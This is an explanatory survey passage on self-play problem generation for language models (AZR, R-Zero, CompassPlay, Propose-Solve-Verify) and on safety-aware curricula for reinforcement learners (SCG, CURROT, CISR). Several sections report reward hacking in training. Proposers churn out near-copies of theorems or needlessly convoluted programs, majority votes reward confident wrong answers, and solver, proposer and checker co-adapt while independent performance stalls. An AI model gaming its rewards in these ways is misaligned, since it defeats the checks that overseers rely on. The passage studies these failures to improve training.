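A majority vote can produce a wrong answer key. Suppose the correct answer is 17, and the solver answers 16 in five of eight attempts and 17 in the other three. If AZR could run a program for this problem, it would reward the three correct attempts and give the proposer 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Chen and colleagues' method would reward the five wrong attempts and give the proposer 1. R-Zero's rule would give the proposer 0.75. Rewarding the wrong attempts would teach the solver to answer 16 more often. Eventually it might do so in all eight attempts, and the problem would look mastered. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) calls confident mistakes that a model can't detect by itself "self-consistent illusions", a term from earlier work.

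Voting can still work when the model is usually right. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training with voting raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 per cent on linear equations. A comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 82.6 and 55.3 per cent. Voting therefore added about 12 points on multiplication but less than 5 on linear equations, where most of the gain came from formatting.

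For coding questions, their proposer writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 32.0 to 39.1 per cent. However, the proposer gets a reward of 1 whenever the solver passes some tests but not all. If one of the five tests is wrong, a perfect program passes only four, so the proposer earns the full reward even if the problem is trivial.

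One remedy for wrong answer keys is to bring in information from outside the model. *Beyond Uncertainty* rewards problems on which several solvers disagree, which helps if the solvers don't all make the same mistakes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human-written examples to R-Zero's loop and filters for problems of medium difficulty. It also describes SPICE, which takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents.

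### Proving the answer

The strictest remedy is to require a proof. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program may receive and what its output must satisfy. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. A program that passes this check meets its specification on every allowed input, whereas one that passes a handful of tests may still fail on an input they didn't cover.

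Verus sometimes rejects correct programs because it can't verify the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore don't penalise failures. They train the solver only on solutions that pass, at most one per problem.

They don't train the proposer. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and the program labels the problem easy if at least 80 per cent of attempts succeed, medium if 20 to 80 per cent do, hard if fewer than 20 per cent do, and impossible if none do. The proposer's prompt contains three problems with each label and asks for a new problem with a given label. This controls difficulty only loosely. Problems meant to be easy had an average success rate of 55 per cent, and those meant to be hard had 36 per cent.

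The system starts from existing specifications derived from human-written problems, so it isn't a zero-data method. On a set of 274 problems, the trained 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6 per cent on the first attempt. A model that practised on the same 274 specifications without inventing new ones solved 34.5 per cent. On problems kept out of training, the first model scored 25.3 per cent and the second 11.0 per cent.

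When Wilf and colleagues trained on every solution without checking it, the score on the 274 problems fell from 65.6 to 31.8 per cent, no better than with no new problems. In this experiment, the new problems were therefore useful only with a reliable checker.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the proposer requires the output to be a sorted list but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct. A program that causes harm could also be proved correct if the specification doesn't rule out that harm.

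### Choosing problems by what they teach

AZR, R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models all choose problems by how well the solver currently does on them. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two equally difficult problems can differ greatly in how much they teach. It estimates how training on a problem would change the solver, and rewards the proposer if that change is in a useful direction.

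The estimate uses *gradients*. A problem's gradient is a long list of numbers that determines how each parameter of the model would change if it trained on that problem's solution. CompassPlay computes one gradient for the new problem and another for a reference set of problems that represents the skills the researchers want. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (g · g_ref) / (|g|·|g_ref|)

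It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose the model had only two parameters and the reference gradient were (1, 0). A problem with gradient (3, 4) would score 3/5 = 0.6, and one with gradient (0, 5) would score 0. If the solver got each right in two attempts out of eight, AZR would give both 0.75. CompassPlay still filters by difficulty, scoring only problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always.

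In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 maths problems with human-approved solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver still practised only on code. Over three runs each, CompassPlay averaged 58.4 per cent on coding tests and 50.4 on maths tests, against 56.9 and 47.7 for AZR's reward. CompassPlay's maths score varied between runs by about as much as its lead. Computing the gradients also takes time, so a full run used 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 71 for AZR. When both had used about 70, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths.

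A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of problems and measures the improvement. In *CompassPlay*'s single run of its own version of SOAR, the method used more compute and was less accurate.

*CompassPlay* used its reference set only for ability, but the same method might also work for safety. Researchers could add a second set of harmful requests with correct refusals, and reject any problem whose gradient points away from it. This would screen problems by what the model would learn from them, which AZR's list of modules can't do. It would catch only the safety losses that the second set represents, and the gradient-based estimate holds only for small training steps.

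### Narrowing variety and stalled progress

A proposer that finds one kind of problem that earns high reward may keep writing it. AZR counters this by showing the model earlier problems and asking for something different. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed prompt instead, the maths score fell by about 5 points and the coding score by about 1. Wilf and colleagues similarly found that replacing a fixed prompt with one that kept changing raised the share of unique problems from 29 to 45 per cent and improved the solver's performance.

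The most extreme case came from CompassPlay's own reward. In a second set of experiments, the model proved theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof also supplied the reference gradient. A copy of the theorem has almost the same gradient, so it scores close to 1. By iteration 75, near-copies made up 96 per cent of the eligible new theorems, many with only the names changed.

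The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the word overlap between the new theorem and the old one, so an exact copy gets zero reward. Near-copies fell below 0.5 per cent, and the solver reached the difficulty-based method's final total with 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. By the end, though, it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, only 21 more than the difficulty-based method. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. These results come from only one run of each method.

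Progress can also stall while the problems stay varied. The 3-billion-parameter AZR model stopped improving at predicting inputs and outputs after about 200 steps, although the larger models kept improving. This may be partly because a proposer can keep the success rate low by making programs longer and more convoluted, without requiring any new skill. Zhao and colleagues found that proposed programs were slightly more complicated than the solver's programs for the same job.

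Updating the problems more often seems to help. When Wilf and colleagues generated 1,000 problems all at once, the solver reached 21.0 per cent on the 274-problem set. It reached 42.3 per cent when they generated the same number over five rounds with training in between, so that each new round could use what the solver had just learned.

A stall may be hard to detect from the training loop's own measurements. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that the solver, the proposer and the checker can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stops improving or declines. For example, the SOAR run in the *CompassPlay* comparison rewarded measured gains on its own reference problems, but ended with a lower coding score than the untrained model (42.2 per cent against 46.6).

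## Safe Curriculum Generation: keeping generated goals away from hazards

Goal GAN, PLR and ALP-GMM choose tasks by how well the learner performs and do not account for harm separately. Koprulu and colleagues tested these generators in environments with hazards and designed Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which also limits the safety cost of each task it sets. SCG extends CURROT, an earlier generator that moves the practice tasks towards the target tasks as directly as the learner's performance allows.

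### Self-paced curricula

CURROT is a *self-paced* method. Such methods start with a distribution of easy tasks and shift it towards the distribution of target tasks, at a speed that depends on the learner's results. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, describe an older version that solves this problem at each update:

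minimise KL(p ‖ μ) subject to E[return on tasks from p] ≥ ζ and KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

Here p is the new distribution of practice tasks, q is the previous one and μ is the target distribution. The researcher sets the performance threshold ζ and the limit ε on how far the distribution can change in one update. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Klink and colleagues found two faults in this rule. First, the performance bar applies only to the average return. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ζ is 0.6. A distribution of 60 per cent trivial tasks and 40 per cent impossible ones has an average return of exactly 0.6, so it meets the bar, but the learner gains nothing from either kind of task.

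The other fault is that the KL divergence ignores how similar two tasks are. When the practice goals have to move from one end of a corridor to the other, the rule can propose fewer goals at the first end and more at the second, without ever proposing one in between. Earlier researchers mostly missed this because they used bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, which move gradually from one place to another.

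### CURROT and the Wasserstein distance

CURROT, short for "curricula via optimal transport", replaces the KL divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*. We can picture the practice goals as a heap of sand on the maze floor, and the target goals as the shape that the sand should end up in. The Wasserstein distance measures the least effort it takes to move the sand into that shape, where carrying a grain further takes more effort. For two equally large sets of goals, the version that CURROT uses is

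W₂(p, μ) = √(smallest possible average of the squared distances between paired goals)

For example, suppose two practice goals are 4 metres apart and each has a target goal 3 metres directly above it. Pairing each practice goal with the target above it gives two distances of 3 metres, while pairing them crosswise gives two of 5 metres. The Wasserstein distance uses the pairing with the shorter distances, so it is 3 metres. If both practice goals move up by a metre, it falls to 2.

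CURROT then solves this problem:

minimise W₂(p, μ) subject to W₂(p, q) ≤ ε and R(x) ≥ ζ for every task x that p can produce

R(x) is the learner's expected return on task x. The threshold now applies to each task separately, so easy tasks can't make up for impossible ones.

In practice, the program keeps a few hundred goals and pairs each with a target goal. For each goal, it samples random positions within ε of the current one, on the side facing the target. It estimates the return at each position from earlier attempts nearby, giving the nearest the most weight. It then moves the goal to the position closest to the target among those with an estimated return of at least ζ. Each goal therefore advances until the next step would be too hard, and the goals tend to gather at the edge of the learner's ability.

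This worked well where there were no hazards. Klink and colleagues tested CURROT in a maze where each task had a goal position and a tolerance, as did tasks in the maze that Koprulu and colleagues later built. CURROT outperformed Goal GAN, ALP-GMM, PLR and the older self-paced method, and only a version that was given the reachable goals in advance did better. CURROT also performed best on the two *TeachMyAgent* tests they tried, although its lead over ALP-GMM was statistically significant in only one.

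### Why the shortest path crosses the hazard

In the hazardous maze, the hazard lies on the left, between the robot's starting corner and the target goals along the top row. A safe route goes along the bottom row, up a column on the right and back along the top.

CURROT starts with easy goals near the robot. As the robot improves, CURROT moves the goals towards the top row, and the most direct path goes straight up through the hazard. A goal in the hazard is also closer to the start than one partway up the right-hand column, so the robot can reach it sooner and the goal meets the performance threshold earlier. In Koprulu and colleagues' runs, CURROT placed most of its early goals in the hazardous area.

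The robot can then either drive into the hazard, which brings a high return and a high cost, or stay out, which is safe but fails the task. The learning algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, pushes it towards staying out by raising the penalty on cost. With a safety threshold of zero, the basic Lagrangian update never lowers this penalty, so practice on a few badly placed goals could leave the robot too cautious on later tasks that it could do safely.

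Koprulu and colleagues call this a misalignment of objectives. The generator searches for tasks with a high return, while the learning algorithm searches for a policy that keeps the cost within its limit. Any generator that ignores cost, not just CURROT, can set a task that scores well on the generator's own criterion but can't be done safely.

The path that CURROT's generated goals take depends on how the researcher measures distance. Klink and colleagues tested this on a grid where a long wall stood between the start and the target goals. CURROT's learners finished with an average return of 0 on the target tasks when the method used straight-line distance, and 0.62 when it used walking distance, which goes around the wall. A researcher with a map of the hazards could presumably define a distance that goes around them too, and CURROT would then avoid them without any cost limit. But this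 requires knowing where the harm is before training starts, and in many tasks harm depends on the learner's actions as well as its location.

Some methods fix the route from the initial tasks to the target tasks in advance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced one such method, *GRADIENT*. The learner's performance determines only how fast the tasks move along the route, so if the route crosses a hazard, *GRADIENT* can slow down but can't go around it.

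### Three goals and three rules

The following example uses invented numbers. It treats the success rate as the return, and each rule picks one goal. The success-rate rule picks the goal with the highest learnability score from Rutherford and colleagues, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. CURROT picks the goal closest to its target among those with a success rate of at least 0.6. The cost-limited rule does the same but also requires an average cost of 0.25 or less.

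| Goal | Success rate | Learnability | Average cost | Distance to target | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end of the bottom row | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 16 | None |
| In the hazard, above the start | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 7 | Success-rate rule, CURROT |
| Halfway up the right-hand column | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 | 9 | Cost-limited rule |

The success-rate rule picks the goal in the hazard because its success rate is closest to 0.5, and CURROT picks the same goal because it is closest to CURROT's target. The goal's average cost is 1.5, which means that the robot spends about six steps in the hazard per attempt, but neither rule uses cost. The cost-limited rule excludes that goal and picks the one in the right-hand column, which is on the safe route to the top row.

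The cost limit applies to the cost that the robot incurs on the way to a goal, so it can allow goals inside the hazard. If the goal above the start lies 4 units from the bottom row and has a tolerance of 5, the robot can succeed without leaving that row, so its cost can fall to 0 and the goal becomes acceptable. SCG set goals like this in the maze. The limit can also rule out a goal on safe ground if the robot keeps cutting through the hazard to get there.

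### A cost limit on every task

SCG chooses its next distribution of tasks by solving

minimise W₂(p, μ) subject to W₂(p, p₊) ≤ ε and, for every task x that p can produce, R(x) ≥ ζ and C(x) ≤ D_task

C(x) is the expected cost of task x under the learner's current policy, and D_task is the highest cost that the generator accepts. The distribution p₊ represents recent tasks that counted as successful. SCG keeps the new distribution close to p₊ but doesn't draw practice tasks from p₊ itself.

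D_task is separate from D, the safety threshold that the learning algorithm uses. Koprulu and colleagues set D to 0 in every experiment, but set D_task to 0.25 in the maze and 1 in the other environments. One step in the maze's hazard has a cost of 0.25, so the generator can keep a task on which the robot averages one hazardous step per attempt, even though the learning algorithm treats any cost as a violation. Setting D_task to zero would probably be too strict early in training, when the robot moves almost at random and is likely to enter the hazard on most tasks near it.

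### Low cost, then high reward, then the target

Few tasks may meet both conditions at the start of training, so SCG first runs a two-phase search and then moves towards the target.

In the first phase, the program looks for safe tasks. It keeps a store of successful tasks, and in this phase a task counts as successful if an attempt at it has a cost no higher than the store's median. New tasks replace old ones, which lowers the median and makes the test stricter. The phase ends when the median cost falls to D_task or below.

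During this phase, p₊ is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, one around each stored task. A cluster's weight depends on how far the task's cost lies below the median. If the median is 2 and two tasks cost 0.5 and 1.5, they lie 1.5 and 0.5 below it, so the first gets three times the weight of the second. The width of a cluster is

σ = max(0.001, 2·(C − D_task) / (C_max − D_task))

where C is the cost of the attempt and C_max is the highest cost seen so far. With D_task = 0.25 and C_max = 4.25, a task that cost 2.25 has a width of 1, while a task that cost 0.25 has the minimum width. The program therefore searches widely around tasks that are still costly, and stays close to tasks that are already safe enough.

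A robot that never leaves its corner would pass the first phase because it incurs no cost. The second phase therefore targets high reward. An attempt now counts as successful if its return is at least the median return in the store, and the phase ends when that median reaches ζ.

In the third phase, SCG moves the tasks towards the target much as CURROT does. According to the paper's text, an attempt is successful if its return is at least ζ and its cost is at most D_task. The pseudocode instead compares both with the medians in the store, which could give different results.

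Switching abruptly from low cost to high reward could undo some of the progress on safety, so SCG can blend the two. In the first phase, the weight on low cost starts at 1 and falls to 0.75 over ten updates, which leaves 0.25 for high reward. In the second phase, the weight on reward rises from 0.75 to 1. Koprulu and colleagues call this *annealing* and used it in the box-pushing environment described below, but not in the maze. *Prioritizing safety via curriculum learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method that had the three phases but no annealing.

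### Constraint violation regret

Constraint violation regret measures how much harm the learner does during training:

regret = Σ max(0, E[C_l] − D), summed over training episodes l = 1, …, L

The cost of episode l is C_l = Σ γᵗ·c_t, where c_t is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor. The expected value is taken over the learner's policy and the generator's tasks at that point.

Suppose the expected costs in four successive episodes are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. With D = 0, the regret is 4.5. With D = 1, it is 2, because only the first episode is over the limit. The max in the formula stops the last two episodes, which are under the limit, from cancelling out the first. So the regret never decreases, and it stops growing once the learner stays within the limit.

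Discounting makes later costs count for less. If γ is 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds about 37 per cent as much to the total as the same collision at the start. This makes sense for choosing a policy, but it is a strange way to count damage, since breaking a robot's arm does as much damage late in an episode as it does early on.

The regret covers only the tasks on which the learner practises. Koprulu and colleagues also computed the regret it would have had on the target tasks at each stage of training. In the maze, this regret levelled off last for SCG, because SCG keeps the robot on easier tasks until it behaves safely on them. If someone stopped training early and sent the robot to the target tasks, it might do more harm than a robot trained for the same time by another method.

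### Results in the maze

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with eight alternatives, all using PPO-Lagrangian to train the learner. Five were existing generators: CURROT, Goal GAN, PLR, ALP-GMM and SPDL, a self-paced method that uses the KL divergence. Two were simple attempts to make CURROT safer. NaiveSafeCURROT subtracts the cost from the reward, and CURROT4Cost replaces the performance threshold with a cost limit. The last alternative was training directly on the target tasks without a curriculum.

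They ran each method ten times in the maze, for 2 million steps per run. The table shows regret on the practice tasks.

| Method | Regret during training | Final policy on the target tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SCG | Lowest of the methods that learned reliably | No cost, highest success rate |
| CURROT | High | No cost, 100% success |
| NaiveSafeCURROT | Similar to SCG or lower | Highest median success rate, but not in every run |
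| CURROT4Cost | Similar to SCG or lower | Success varied widely between runs |
| Direct training | Lowest of all | Succeeded in some runs only |
| ALP-GMM and PLR | Rose very quickly | Failed |
| Goal GAN | Rose quickly, but less than ALP-GMM and PLR | Failed |

Surprisingly, CURROT's robots ended up taking the safe route even though its early goals were mostly in the hazard. The extra harm the robots did in training would therefore matter only outside a simulator.

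Direct training had the lowest regret of all. The abstract says SCG had the least constraint violation during training, but in the maze this is true only among the methods that learned the task reliably. The 2024 paper acknowledges that SCG didn't have the lowest violation there. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that direct training may have made the robot too conservative. This is plausible because the target goals are all far from the start, and a robot that rarely succeeds has little reason to risk the hazard.

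The researcher therefore has to decide how much extra harm to accept for reliable learning. SCG limits the cost of each task but not the total harm over training.

### A car and a box

The other environments use Safety-Gymnasium, and Koprulu and colleagues ran each method five times in each environment. In *safety-goal*, the learner drives a simulated car to a goal using readings of its distance to surrounding objects. In *safety-push*, it must push a box to the goal. The hazards lie in the middle, with a safe corridor on either side, and the learner can get stuck in a dead end and incur a high cost.

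SCG's learners reached zero cost and the highest success rate in both environments, and had the lowest regret in safety-push. In safety-goal, NaiveSafeCURROT and CURROT4Cost ended with regret about as low as SCG's but learned less reliably. CURROT's learners were safe at the end of training in both environments but succeeded less often than SCG's. The curricula again differed in safety-push, where CURROT sent its goals through the hazards while SCG split them between the two corridors.

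Training directly on the target tasks did quite well in safety-goal, where the reward is dense and a curriculum matters less. Its regret was the lowest in the maze but among the highest in safety-push, so it is not a dependable way to limit harm either.

Koprulu and colleagues also tried direct training in safety-push with three other constrained learning algorithms. All three had high regret and failed in several runs, so the problem wasn't specific to PPO-Lagrangian. But they didn't combine SCG with these algorithms, so its benefit might depend on which algorithm the learner uses. In a fourth environment, *safety-passage*, SCG again had the best combination of safety and success.

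### Goal GAN, PLR and ALP-GMM among hazards

Goal GAN, PLR and ALP-GMM did badly in most of these tests. In the maze, they had similar success rates throughout training and all failed on the target tasks. In safety-passage, they were far behind on both safety and performance. The main exception was ALP-GMM in safety-push, which succeeded about as often as CURROT but caused more harm. Its mixture of clusters can cover two corridors at once, which may have helped.

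These generators' neglect of cost does not fully explain this, because they also cannot aim at a particular set of target tasks. They search the whole context space for suitable tasks, whereas the maze's target goals are only along the top row. PLR also assumes discrete levels, while these contexts vary continuously. Klink and colleagues found that the same methods focused less on the target tasks than CURROT even without hazards. In their maze, these methods still generated goals with loose tolerances near the end of training.

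Comparing CURROT with SCG is a better test of whether cost matters, because both aim at the target and SCG differs mainly in how it handles cost. SCG had lower regret in every environment and learned more reliably outside the maze. But the environments somewhat favour SCG, because Koprulu and colleagues designed them so that the direct path to the target crosses a hazard and a safe detour exists. The experiments therefore show that performance-driven generators can send a learner into danger, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary environment.

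### Why subtracting the cost wasn't enough

NaiveSafeCURROT penalises the reward by the cost and accepts a task if

R(x) − C(x) ≥ ζ

With ζ = 0.6, a task with a return of 1 and a cost of 0.4 passes, since the difference is exactly 0.6. The cost exceeds the 0.25 that SCG would allow, but the high return offsets it. A task with a return of 0.55 and no cost fails, although it is safe and may be just what the robot should practise.

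Changing the size of the penalty wouldn't remove the problem. Doubling it would exclude the first task, but a more rewarding task could still offset its cost, and the second task would still fail. Ray and colleagues objected to fixed penalties in the learner's reward, and their objection applies equally to choosing tasks. SCG avoids this problem by testing return and cost separately. This also lets it look for safe tasks first and rewarding ones later, which a single combined score can't do.

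CURROT4Cost has the opposite weakness. It accepts any task with a low cost, so if the robot stays in its corner, every goal in the maze qualifies, including those on the top row. The program can then move all the goals to the target before the robot has learned anything. Koprulu and colleagues also found that this version failed to identify that goals placed on hazards could lead to high regret.

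### Which parts of SCG matter

Koprulu and colleagues removed parts of SCG one at a time in safety-push, with five runs per version. Without the second phase, which searches for high reward, regret stayed about as low as with full SCG, but learning was slightly slower. Without the first phase, which searches for low cost, regret was slightly higher and several runs ended with an unsafe policy. Removing the annealing also raised regret a little.

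Removing both search phases, so that SCG moved towards the target from the start, made the largest difference. This version had the highest regret, learned most slowly and was the only one whose median run did not reach the highest success rate. It still had a cost limit on every task, so adding a cost limit to CURROT is not enough, probably because the agent has few safe tasks to build on at first. When no candidate task meets the required performance level, CURROT picks the one with the highest expected return, which may lead the agent back into a hazard.

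Tightening the limit D_task from 1 to 0.5 lowered regret in some runs, but results varied much more and several final policies were unsafe. Weighting low cost and high reward equally produced the highest regret of the blends tested. Annealing over 5 or 20 updates instead of 10 lowered the success rate and made regret less predictable.

This sensitivity makes SCG harder to use where safety matters most. Koprulu and colleagues searched over several settings for each method, which is harmless in a simulator. On a physical robot, every trial run would add collisions that the final run's regret wouldn't include.

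### Averages, estimates and missing costs

SCG doesn't guarantee any upper limit on its regret. Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining SCG with a learning algorithm that does guarantee safety during training. The learner would then be safe whatever the generator proposed, and SCG would mainly affect how fast it learned. In 2024 they planned to find guarantees that cover both the generator and the learner. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) aims to improve probabilistic guarantees by generating scenarios.

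Another weakness is that SCG depends on the tasks it starts with. If these are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find safe ones, and the robot does harm in the meantime. SCG learns which tasks are dangerous only from the cost the robot incurs on them, which is acceptable if a hazard causes minor damage but not if it destroys the robot. SCG also never intervenes during an episode, unlike methods in which a teacher moves the learner back to a safe state.

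The limit on each task applies to the average cost, so, like any limit on expected cost, it can hide rare but serious failures. The regret also doesn't distinguish these from frequent, minor failures, because one episode with a cost of 10 adds as much as forty episodes with a cost of 0.25 each.

The program also has to estimate these averages from limited data. It often has only one attempt at a given goal, and in the search phases it labels the goal by that attempt alone. If the robot enters the hazard half the time on its way to a goal, one attempt has an even chance of making the goal look safe. Attempts at nearby goals help to correct this, but they can also mislead, because two goals on either side of a hazard's edge may be close together and have very different costs.

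Koprulu and colleagues checked whether the average over all target tasks hid problems with particular goals by testing the final policies on individual goals with the tightest tolerance. The median policy had no cost and succeeded on nearly all of them, except for some goals just above the hazards in safety-goal. This is reassuring about differences between goals, but a median across training runs gives little information about the worst episodes.

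SCG accounts only for harms that someone included in the cost function. If the function left out damage to a fragile vase, SCG would assign zero cost to a task that breaks it, and might even select that task over a safe one with a small cost.

### Later methods and a simpler alternative

Newer generators still build on CURROT. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, builds on CURROT's original rule, which limits how far the tasks move and requires a minimum return but does not limit cost.

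*Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) takes a simpler approach to safety. A person designs a sequence of tasks that gradually become more like the target, each introducing one new difficulty, such as a hazard on the straight line to the goal. The early tasks can leave out some of the hazards, whereas SCG keeps the hazards where they are and moves the goal. Simão also worked on SCG, so this paper isn't independent support for the idea that a curriculum can make learning safer.

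In the basic version, the learner changes task on a fixed schedule, after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 blocks of 1,000 steps. In the adaptive version, the program counts the blocks in which the learner completes an episode and its expected cost is at most

β × (cost limit)

The learner moves on once the count reaches a chosen number κ. The cost limit in Toonen and Simão's experiments was 5, so with β = 0.5 only blocks with an expected cost of 2.5 or less would count. A β above 1 gets the learner to the target sooner, while a β below 1 makes it practise until it is safer than the target requires. They report that their framework reduces constraint violation regret with minimal loss in task performance.

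This rule is much easier to understand and adjust than SCG's three phases, but a person must design and order the tasks. The blocks that count also don't have to be consecutive, so with κ = 10, a learner that stayed within the limit in only 10 of its last 100 blocks would still move on to a more dangerous task.

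## Curriculum induction: rescuing the agent while it practises

SCG detects that a task is dangerous only after the learner has incurred a cost on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) instead presents a method, CISR (pronounced "Caesar"), that leaves the danger in the task and moves the learner to safety just before it reaches the danger. The paper compares this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. A parent fits training wheels, later runs alongside to catch the child, and finally lets the child ride alone. In CISR, a program called the teacher chooses which safeguard the learner trains with and when to change it. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the learner's task.

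### Interventions

An *intervention* consists of a set of trigger states, D_i, and a reset rule, T_i. When the learner enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a state outside D_i that the reset rule selects. In Koprulu and colleagues' maze, the trigger states could be the hazard and a strip of floor around it. The reset rule could return the robot to where it was one step earlier or to its starting corner.

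Each intervention turns the original task M into a modified task M_i. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then the modified task has

P_i(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) when s is outside D_i, and T_i(s′ | s) when s is in D_i

The teacher changes only what happens when the learner enters a trigger state, and the goal stays where it was. The learner gets no reward for the step in which the teacher moves it.

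A rescue doesn't reduce the reward either, so the learner could come to rely on it. The teacher therefore limits rescues, and the learner has to solve

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[visits to unsafe states] ≤ κ_i and E[visits to trigger states] ≤ τ_i

A Lagrangian method penalises the learner for exceeding these limits. The original task has only one limit, κ, on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. An unsafe state ends the episode, so κ also limits the probability of failure.

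### Two propositions about safety

The first proposition is about the learner's safety after the teacher has gone:

if τ_i + κ_i ≤ κ, then Π(M_i) ⊆ Π(M)

Π(M) is the set of policies that meet the limit in the original task, and Π(M_i) is the set that meets both limits in the modified task. If the teacher's limits are strict enough, every policy in Π(M_i) is also in Π(M), so a policy that is safe enough with the teacher present is also safe enough without it.

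This works because the two tasks are identical until the first rescue. Suppose the learner averages at most 0.05 rescues per episode and never reaches an unsafe state. Without the teacher, at worst every episode that would have needed a rescue ends in failure, which is at most 5 per cent of episodes. The proposition assumes that the learner has found a policy within the teacher's limits, which a real learning algorithm may not manage in the time available. It also relies on failure ending the episode. If the robot could stay in a hazard for many steps, one missed rescue could add many visits to unsafe states.

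The second proposition is about safety during practice:

if D ⊆ D_i, and P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every s′ in D, every s outside D_i and every action a, then the learner never enters D while it trains in M_i

Every state in the set of unsafe states, D, must be a trigger state, and no single step may lead from a non-trigger state into D. If the maze robot moves at most one unit per step, a strip of trigger states slightly more than one unit wide around the hazard is enough. That strip is too narrow if the robot can sometimes slide two units, because it could then cross the strip in one step.

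The proof holds for any policy, so even a learner that moves at random is safe. But it assumes that the reset always works and that the designer has identified every unsafe state. Turchetta and colleagues point out that aircraft systems for preventing stalls and collisions already come close to this standard. They also acknowledge that designing the interventions may take some local knowledge of how the environment behaves, although the teacher doesn't need a model of it.

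### How the teacher learns the order

If every intervention meets the second proposition's conditions, the learner is safe regardless of their order, so the teacher can choose the order that produces the best learner.

Its rule consists of a short sequence of interventions and a pair of thresholds for each switch between them. The learner moves to the next intervention when its average return is high enough and its rate of constraint violations is low enough. A rule with two switches therefore needs seven numbers, three to name the interventions and four for the thresholds.

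The teacher tests a rule by training a new learner with it from scratch and measuring that learner's final return. Because each test takes a lot of computation, the teacher chooses which rules to test using Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to such problems. A statistical model predicts the final return of each untried rule and how uncertain that prediction is. The teacher then tries the rule with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted return plus the margin of uncertainty. For example, it might choose a rule with a predicted return of 3.5, give or take 1, over one with a predicted return of 4, give or take 0.2, because the first could reach 4.5. The teacher uses the result to improve the model, then picks a new rule for the next learner.

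### Frozen Lake

In Frozen Lake, the learner crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal without falling into a lake. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and sideways otherwise. Two of the teacher's three interventions are soft resets, which act one or two squares from a lake and put the learner back where it was a step earlier. The third is a hard reset, which acts one square from a lake and sends the learner back to the start.

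Learners that trained only with the hard reset never reached the goal in the final test, because constant restarts kept them from exploring far enough to find it. Those that trained only with a soft reset succeeded in 83 to 85 per cent of test episodes. They found the goal during practice, but a mistake there lost them only one step, and mistakes had worse consequences in the test.

The optimised curriculum starts with a soft reset, so the learner can find the goal, and then switches to the hard reset, which is more like the real task. Its learners succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for learners that trained without a teacher. An earlier curriculum method, which had to try out the interventions afresh on every learner, reached 57.4 per cent. During training, learners without a teacher fell into lakes about 3,076 times each, while none of the learners with a teacher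 fell in.

### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the learner must land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground. The ground changes in every episode and the learner can't sense how far away it is, so landing on the pad is the only safe option. Both interventions keep the craft inside a funnel above the pad, which is narrow for one intervention and wide for the other. If the craft leaves the funnel, or comes down over the pad too fast or at too steep an angle, the teacher stops it and moves it to a safer position.

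Each row of the table shows averages over ten learners. A failure is a crash or a flight off the side of the map. Some episodes ran out of time before either a failure or a landing.

| Safeguard during training | Success in the test (%) | Failures in the test (%) | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 88.4 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel throughout | 72.4 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
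| Wide funnel throughout | 81.4 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| None | 90.1 | 7.9 | 1,228.8 |
| Optimised curriculum, noisy sensors | 86.7 | 10.5 | 2.95 |
| None, noisy sensors | 85.5 | 11.8 | 1,651.9 |
| Optimised curriculum, smaller network | 92.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| None, smaller network | 92.4 | 6.1 | 1,368.1 |

The narrow funnel guides the craft to the pad quickly, but the learner sees too little of the space to cope without the funnel. The wide funnel is closer to the real task but slows learning. The optimised curriculum uses the narrow funnel first and then the wide one. The few training failures occurred because these interventions don't fully meet the conditions of the second proposition.

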